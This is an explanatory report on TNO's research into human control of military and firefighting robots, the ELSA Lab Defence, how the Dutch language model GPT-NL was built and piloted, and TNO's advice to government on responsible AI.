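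Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town in the fictional country of Maresland. An explosion had hit a block of flats, and nobody knew whether it was an accident or an attack. One team had to find and rescue victims, while another covertly gathered intelligence to prevent a second attack. Each team in the scenario had three soldiers and five robots. The researchers varied the situation, for instance by sending the robot out of sight, having it search a house or cutting the network connection.

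Several soldiers said that meaningful human control was important but should not increase their workload by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Some worried that they could not tell whether a robot in view was their own or the enemy's. The researchers responded with new design requirements that the system limit communication and keep soldiers aware of where the robot is and what it is doing. They suggested more prior control as one way to reduce the workload.

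A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop on values. They went through the scenario again and mapped what mattered to them in the mission, the robot and their cooperation with it. They discussed how to balance the safety of civilians against their own, and one said that care should always come before speed. They wanted robots in a supporting role, with people responsible and human judgement still essential for triage. They also raised practical objections. A camera 70 centimetres above the ground can miss a victim whom a standing person would see, and an enemy who spots the robot knows that troops are probably close behind.

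The study produced remarks and requirements but no scores, and it did not compare team designs. It can show what a designer should consider, but not whether the soldiers had control. Their complaint about approvals has support outside TNO. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a chapter on military robots, criticises meaningful human control for assuming that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them, and proposes "meaningful human command" as the next step.

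### A firefighting robot that hands over decisions

Delft University of Technology did most of the work on the largest of these experiments. For *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman recruited 72 people from the university and their personal contacts. Neerincx works at both TNO and Delft, and the other two work at Delft, whose ethics committee approved the study. The simulation ran on software by Van der Waa and Haije, who also co-wrote the 2021 triage study.

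Participants supervised a robot that searched a burning building with 14 offices, a task based on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its own robot. The agent estimated how morally sensitive each decision was and gave the most sensitive ones to the participant. It used formulas that the researchers had fitted to ratings by 54 people. For the decision to send in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the formula was:

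M = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91T − 0.48D

R is the number of minutes left before the burning building collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit, D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire, and each is otherwise 0. If 40 minutes are left, the temperature is above the limit and the victim is far from the source, M is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47.

Each participant worked with two agents. The less autonomous one handed over decisions that scored above 3.5, so it would leave this rescue to the participant. The more autonomous one handed over only decisions that scored above 5, so it would make this decision itself. With 20 minutes left, M would be 5.47 and both agents would hand it over. Participants could also take a decision back from an agent or return one to it.

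Verhagen and colleagues combined participants' experienced control with four other scores: awareness of the situation, understanding of the agent, appropriate interventions and recognition of one's own moral responsibility. They used the lowest of the five as the overall score, reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest part. An earlier study, *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, had asked a focus group of five experts how to measure control in this kind of team.

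Control averaged 51% with the less autonomous agent and 47% with the more autonomous one, a statistically significant but small difference (effect size 0.26). Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the more autonomous agent kept decisions that the researchers thought a person should make, and participants lost points for any they did not take back. They took back only 27%. Participants also had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent, rating it as more ethical and sincere (effect size 0.36), and overruled its division of tasks less often (effect size 0.63).

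Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the agents, although one left them 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five preferred neither. Supervisors can make little use of a right to intervene if they do not notice how many decisions the machine is making.

The researchers also varied the agent's explanations. Participants took over more decisions when the agent listed the possible consequences of each option than when it showed how each factor affected its estimate or gave no further information. The explanations did not significantly change the overall control score, but their effect on takeovers is more encouraging than the triage study, where participants hardly read the explanations. The firefighting agents presented the consequences visually at the moment of choice, which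 is close to what one of the health professionals had asked for.

### What the results mean for control set in advance

In both triage studies and the firefighting experiment, people responded better to agents that left them a part in the decisions. The soldiers' wish for fewer approvals is compatible with this, because a person can want to decide the important cases without confirming every movement of a robot. Task sharing is meant to allow this, but it depends on software that recognises the important cases, and it can be tiring. In the firefighting study, experienced control, which includes keeping an overview and coping with time pressure, was more often the weakest score with the less autonomous agent.

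The results are less favourable to prior control. Van Diggelen and colleagues proposed it to reduce the soldiers' workload but did not test it with them. The health professionals who tested it gained no sense of control from it. However, the triage studies used a poor version, in which participants answered a few questions about four personal characteristics and could not rehearse or correct the result. None of these experiments shows whether the testing and revision in the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop would work better.

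Supporters of the goal function could also fairly reply that the operator does not need to feel in control, since the legislator and the commander set the weights, but the tracing condition still requires someone to recognise their own responsibility. The health professionals felt little responsibility for decisions that software had derived from their own answers within the same two-hour session, and a member of parliament who voted on the weights years earlier may feel even less.

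### From the laboratory to weapons

Like military decisions, triage and rescue involve time pressure, scarce resources and risk to life, but everyone in the simulations was there to be helped. No patient hid, pretended to be someone else or tried to deceive the software, and the symptoms on the screen were correct. An operator choosing a target may not know who the people in view are, and the enemy has reason to mislead the system.

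The agents were also easier to understand than many military systems would be. They followed fixed rules or short formulas, but participants still misjudged them or failed to notice what they were doing. People may find a system based on machine learning harder to predict. Training could help, as the soldiers expected, but most participants worked with each agent for only one short session. One study had seven professionals and another had eight soldiers, so the results can reveal problems but give little indication of how common they are.

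TNO says its test can measure the degree of human control "in a laboratory setting". Its Soesterberg site has simulators for studying military action without expensive field tests, and TNO's *Time setters* (2023) describes adding unmanned vehicles to which a crew can assign tasks. No published TNO test of meaningful human control with a weapon system, or in the field, has been found. Unpublished ones may exist, since the Dutch government referred in 2022 to experiments with autonomous weapon systems. In 2023, Elands and colleagues described the feedback loop as promising but "still heavily under research".

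## Programmes in practice: the ELSA Lab Defence, GPT-NL and advice to government

TNO also runs programmes that apply its ideas about values and control outside the laboratory. The ELSA Lab Defence deals with military AI. The others are mostly civil, but some of their systems are closer to everyday use.

### The ELSA Lab Defence

TNO leads the ELSA Lab Defence, which studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) of military AI. Its partners include the Ministry of Defence, Leiden University and the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. The Dutch Research Agenda (NWA), a public funding scheme, funds the lab. Leiden University's *ELSA Lab Defence* describes a four-year project within the period 2022 to 2027, and the Asser Institute's *ELSA Lab Defence* gives June 2023 as the start.

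The lab aims to develop a method for analysing, designing and evaluating military AI in the context in which people use it. Its cases include non-lethal robots and AI that counters cognitive warfare, that is, attempts to influence how soldiers or citizens think and decide, for instance through disinformation. The cognitive warfare case shows that human control matters even where there is no weapon, because software that wrongly labels a message as hostile propaganda could lead the authorities to act against someone who merely holds an unpopular opinion. Deciding how to respond to such a label is a moral decision under van Diggelen and colleagues' broad definition.

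4TU.Ethics' *Human-centred AI for an inclusive society* explains how ELSA labs turn values into a design. Researchers first gather the values of the people who design, use or are affected by a system. They then translate each value into norms, and each norm into design requirements. For the surveillance drone discussed earlier, the value could be privacy, the norm to record no more about bystanders than the search requires, and the design requirement a minimum height above houses. There is no single correct translation, so designers should document their choices and reasons for others to review.

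The lab also studies how defence personnel and the public perceive military AI, and how their views change over time and between contexts. The descriptions by Leiden and the Asser Institute state this aim but give no survey results. Surveys could show, for example, whether people who accept a robot that searches for victims would also accept its use in an attack. They would be weaker evidence of actual control, since in TNO's second triage experiment participants' ratings and their compliance with the guidelines gave different results.

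The lab's stated goal is an "independent" ecosystem for the responsible use of military AI. Its NWA funding supports that independence, and university researchers can publish criticism under their own names. But they need the ministry for access to soldiers, equipment and realistic cases, which gives the ministry some influence over what they can examine. TNO also regularly supplies research to the ministry. By choosing non-lethal robots, the lab avoids the weapons that states argue about most. A published recommendation against a system the ministry wanted would be better evidence of the lab's independence than its funding.

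### How GPT-NL obtained its data

GPT-NL is a Dutch and English language model. TNO is building it with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI). The Ministry of Economic Affairs pledged €13.5 million, according to TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023). The model is mainly for civil use, but TNO also wants to try it on its own classified documents, which it cannot send to a commercial service.

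Most developers of large language models have trained them on text from the internet without asking the owners. The GPT-NL team uses text that it has permission to use, or that is in the public domain or under an open licence. The table gives some of the sources listed in *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), with the team's rating of each source's quality.

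| Source | Basis for using it | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and hearings of about 350 municipalities, water boards and provinces | Public government records | High |
| National and regional newspapers | Agreement with publishers | High |
| Dutch pages from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web | Open licence or public domain | Medium |
| YouTube transcripts | Open licence | Low, because automatic transcripts contain many errors |
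| Provincial archives of North Holland | More than 100 years old | Low, because software misreads scanned documents |

The newspapers came from a 2025 agreement with more than 30 publishers and the news agency ANP, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch publishers support ethical training of AI model*. Silicon Canals' *Dutch news publishers, TNO to build GPT-NL* reported that the agreement gave the team over 20 billion tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. Publishers receive a share of the revenue and can join a Content Board that has a say in the model's future.

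Publishers also wanted to be able to leave. The team originally planned to let them withdraw at any time, but removing their text would mean retraining the model and getting every user to switch to the new version. Under the compromise described in TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), the team either takes measures to keep a departing publisher's content out of the model's answers or continues to pay the publisher until a new version appears.

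The team removed e-mail addresses and telephone numbers, which add little to a model's knowledge, and built filters for information about public figures. It also published an assessment of the privacy risks. In TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), Jesse van Oort, who led the data collection, says that "you never get data that comes out completely clean". Open licences also carry a risk, because someone may upload a video or text under a licence they had no right to grant. The claim that the data is lawful is therefore strongest for the newspapers and government records, where the team knows who supplied the text.

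According to Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority used the GPT-NL project as an example in discussions of what privacy law allows, and its French counterpart adapted its guidance in light of the project's experience. The article largely relays the project team's own account, and GPT-NL won one of the Dutch Privacy Awards, which Privacy First runs.

### Training and test results

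GPT-NL has 26 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its design follows Google's Gemma 3, but the team started with random parameters so that the model would not inherit anything from text of unknown origin. The team trained the model on SURF's Snellius supercomputer between June and December 2025, with interruptions. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues give conflicting figures for the hardware, from 88 H100 processors to 220 machines with several such processors each.

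The team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens. By its figures, about 55% were English, 23% Dutch and 14% computer code, and the rest were in other languages. To reach the Dutch share, the team had to repeat texts many times. It began with about 21 billion Dutch tokens and repeated them to reach 140 billion in the first round, using each text between six and seven times on average. Newspapers and other new material then raised the supply to about 61 billion, and the team used each Dutch text about twice in each of the next two rounds. The publishers' agreement therefore helped with a shortage of Dutch text, although newspapers make up a small part of the training data.

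The team designed GPT-NL to summarise texts, simplify them and answer questions from documents the user supplies. In the progress report, product manager Saskia Lensink says that it summarises better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3". GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this is little evidence of how GPT-NL compares with models an office could buy in 2026. The team also uses EuroEval, a set of tests for European languages, and corrects for tests that suit Dutch poorly.

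### The pilots and the planned release

Five pilots began in February 2026, and three of them compare GPT-NL with models already in use. One involves HIP, an assistant that helps civil servants write clear letters about matters such as debts and benefits, and another involves a digital assistant that answers questions from the government website Overheid.nl. In the third, the NFI is training the model further on forensic data to see whether it sorts evidence better than the institute's existing models. A fourth pilot tests GPT-NL in Gem, a municipal chatbot that held nearly 70,000 conversations in 2024. The government IT organisation ICTU installed the model on its own computers, and 27 municipalities took part, according to HSD Foundation's *GPT-NL* (2026).

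TNO runs the fifth pilot on its own work. Its internal rule for generative AI is "Copilot, unless", which makes Microsoft's assistant the default. The pilot covers the exceptions, such as confidential projects.

Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) pointed out that none of the first five pilots came from the open market. The Interior Ministry paid for three, and TNO and the NFI run the others. Later participants also have ties to the project. The national library is testing the model on texts more than 140 years old. The publisher DPG Media, which belongs to the association that supplied the newspapers, is trying it in a newsroom.

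TNO planned a wider release of GPT‑NL for the second half of 2026, but this had probably not happened by late November. At that time, TNO's project page, *GPT‑NL*, still did not announce it and gave no results from the comparisons with commercial models. CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL*, on the library's pilot, describes version 1.0 as a beta that launching partners are testing.

### Whether a small Dutch model is worth having

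About 25 people work on GPT-NL. Computer Weekly judged that €13.5 million could not pay for the continued investment needed to compete with the leading models, but the team does not aim to do so. IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026) argues that a "good enough" model may be what Europe needs. This is plausible for narrow tasks. A modest model can summarise a letter clearly and, with further training, can be useful for sorting one kind of evidence. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that advises people about their debts, because a wrong answer could cost them money.

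Confidentiality alone does not justify building a new model, because Google publishes the weights of Gemma 3 and a ministry could run it on its own servers without sending documents to anyone. GPT-NL's advantages are that users know where its training text came from and that Dutch public institutions decide what happens to the next version. TNO releases the weights under a controlled licence so it knows who uses the model and can tell them when a data supplier withdraws. Dutch control is incomplete because the project depends on American processors and further state funding. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advised the team, says the Netherlands often finds the initial capital for such projects but much less often the money for the next step.

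Dutch control over GPT-NL also does not ensure human control over its use. An official could accept a poor summary from the model as easily as participants in the triage studies accepted poor advice.

### Appl.AI and measuring values

Appl.AI is TNO's programme for applied AI research. TNO's *Responsible decision-making between people and machines* describes the two main lines of the organisation's AI work as responsible decisions by people and machines, and safe autonomous systems in an open world. The first includes sensitive uses such as recruitment and predicting reoffending, where a system may be biased or unable to explain its result.

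TNO's project on Moral Models for AI Safety is close to its military research. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* gives the example of a self-driving car that may have to pull over illegally to let an ambulance pass. The project divides the work into four steps:

1. **Identify the values.** People affected by the system say what matters to them, such as road safety, obeying the law and getting a patient to hospital.
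2. **Specify them.** Researchers turn the values into behaviour. They might allow the car to mount an empty pavement at walking pace, for example.
3. **Implement them.** Engineers put the specification into the car's software as a moral model.
4. **Keep checking.** The team evaluates the car's behaviour and adapts it as values change.

TNO writes that the car could then calculate "the morally just behaviour in every imaginable situation". This claim goes further than Elands and colleagues, who expected gaps in a system's model and kept a human operator to handle them. Their version is more plausible, because no group of stakeholders can anticipate everything that happens on a road, let alone in a war.

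*Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* applied the first two steps to a healthcare app that detects and helps prevent sudden worsening of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. In workshops, stakeholders identified values such as patients' autonomy and worked out what they meant for the design. Autonomy could mean, for instance, that the patient decides whether the app alerts a doctor. The study shows how to turn an abstract value into a design choice, but a finished app might still fail to respect that value in daily use.

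TNO is developing an instrument to check for such failures. According to Engineers Online's *TNO ontwikkelt meetinstrument om verantwoord gedrag van AI te controleren* (November 2026), it is meant to show how closely AI systems keep in practice to values set beforehand, such as privacy and safety. An organisation using such an instrument has to link each value to something it can observe. For privacy in a municipal chatbot, for example, it might count how often the answers reveal personal data and decide what rate is unacceptable.

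The difficult part is choosing a measure that captures the value, as Van den Bosch and colleagues found with their score for moral control. Language models are also hard to measure because they can answer the same question differently each time. TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026) also uses the example of a municipal chatbot, and explains that evaluating language models is far more complex than evaluating traditional software. A useful first test of the new instrument would be to try it on systems built to violate a value and see whether the scores fall.

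### Advice to ministries

TNO's advice on AI in public services is more cautious than its plans for moral models. A TNO study warned that the government cannot simply start letting algorithms determine decisions, according to the trade publication Computable. One example was deciding who qualifies for help with debts, where bias in the data or the algorithm can lead to discrimination. TNO recommended writing standards and then running trials, so that officials discover the risks before the system affects people's lives.

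Officials also have to combine technical, legal, ethical and organisational requirements. TNO's *Verantwoorde AI door het faciliteren van bewuste keuzes* (2024), a white paper on lessons from the public sector, observes that attention is shifting towards the obligations that come with AI as the requirements of the EU's AI Act become more explicit. It argues that organisations should consider both values and risks at the right moment, so that they can still use AI in a worthwhile way. TNO's AI Oversight Lab gives public bodies practical help with such decisions.

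The clearest effect of this work on public rules is a guideline for profiling algorithms, which select citizens for further review. TNO helped write it, and the Dutch standards body NEN published it in 2026. In TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), the scientist Cor Veenman says that an algorithm "has no understanding of cultural context, yet it still differentiates". An algorithm that receives no data on ethnicity can still select one group more often, for example because it uses postcodes. The guideline gives agencies a practical way to check whether an algorithm is fair, but it will make a difference only if they apply it and change or abandon the algorithms that fail.

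TNO has also advised on a market in which it has an interest. In September 2026, Digital Government, a Dutch government website, announced a TNO study of open and European language models for the Interior Ministry. TNO is building one of these models, GPT-NL, and the ministry is paying for three of the model's pilots. That experience makes TNO well qualified to do the study, but the ministry would have good reason to get a second opinion from an organisation without its own model.
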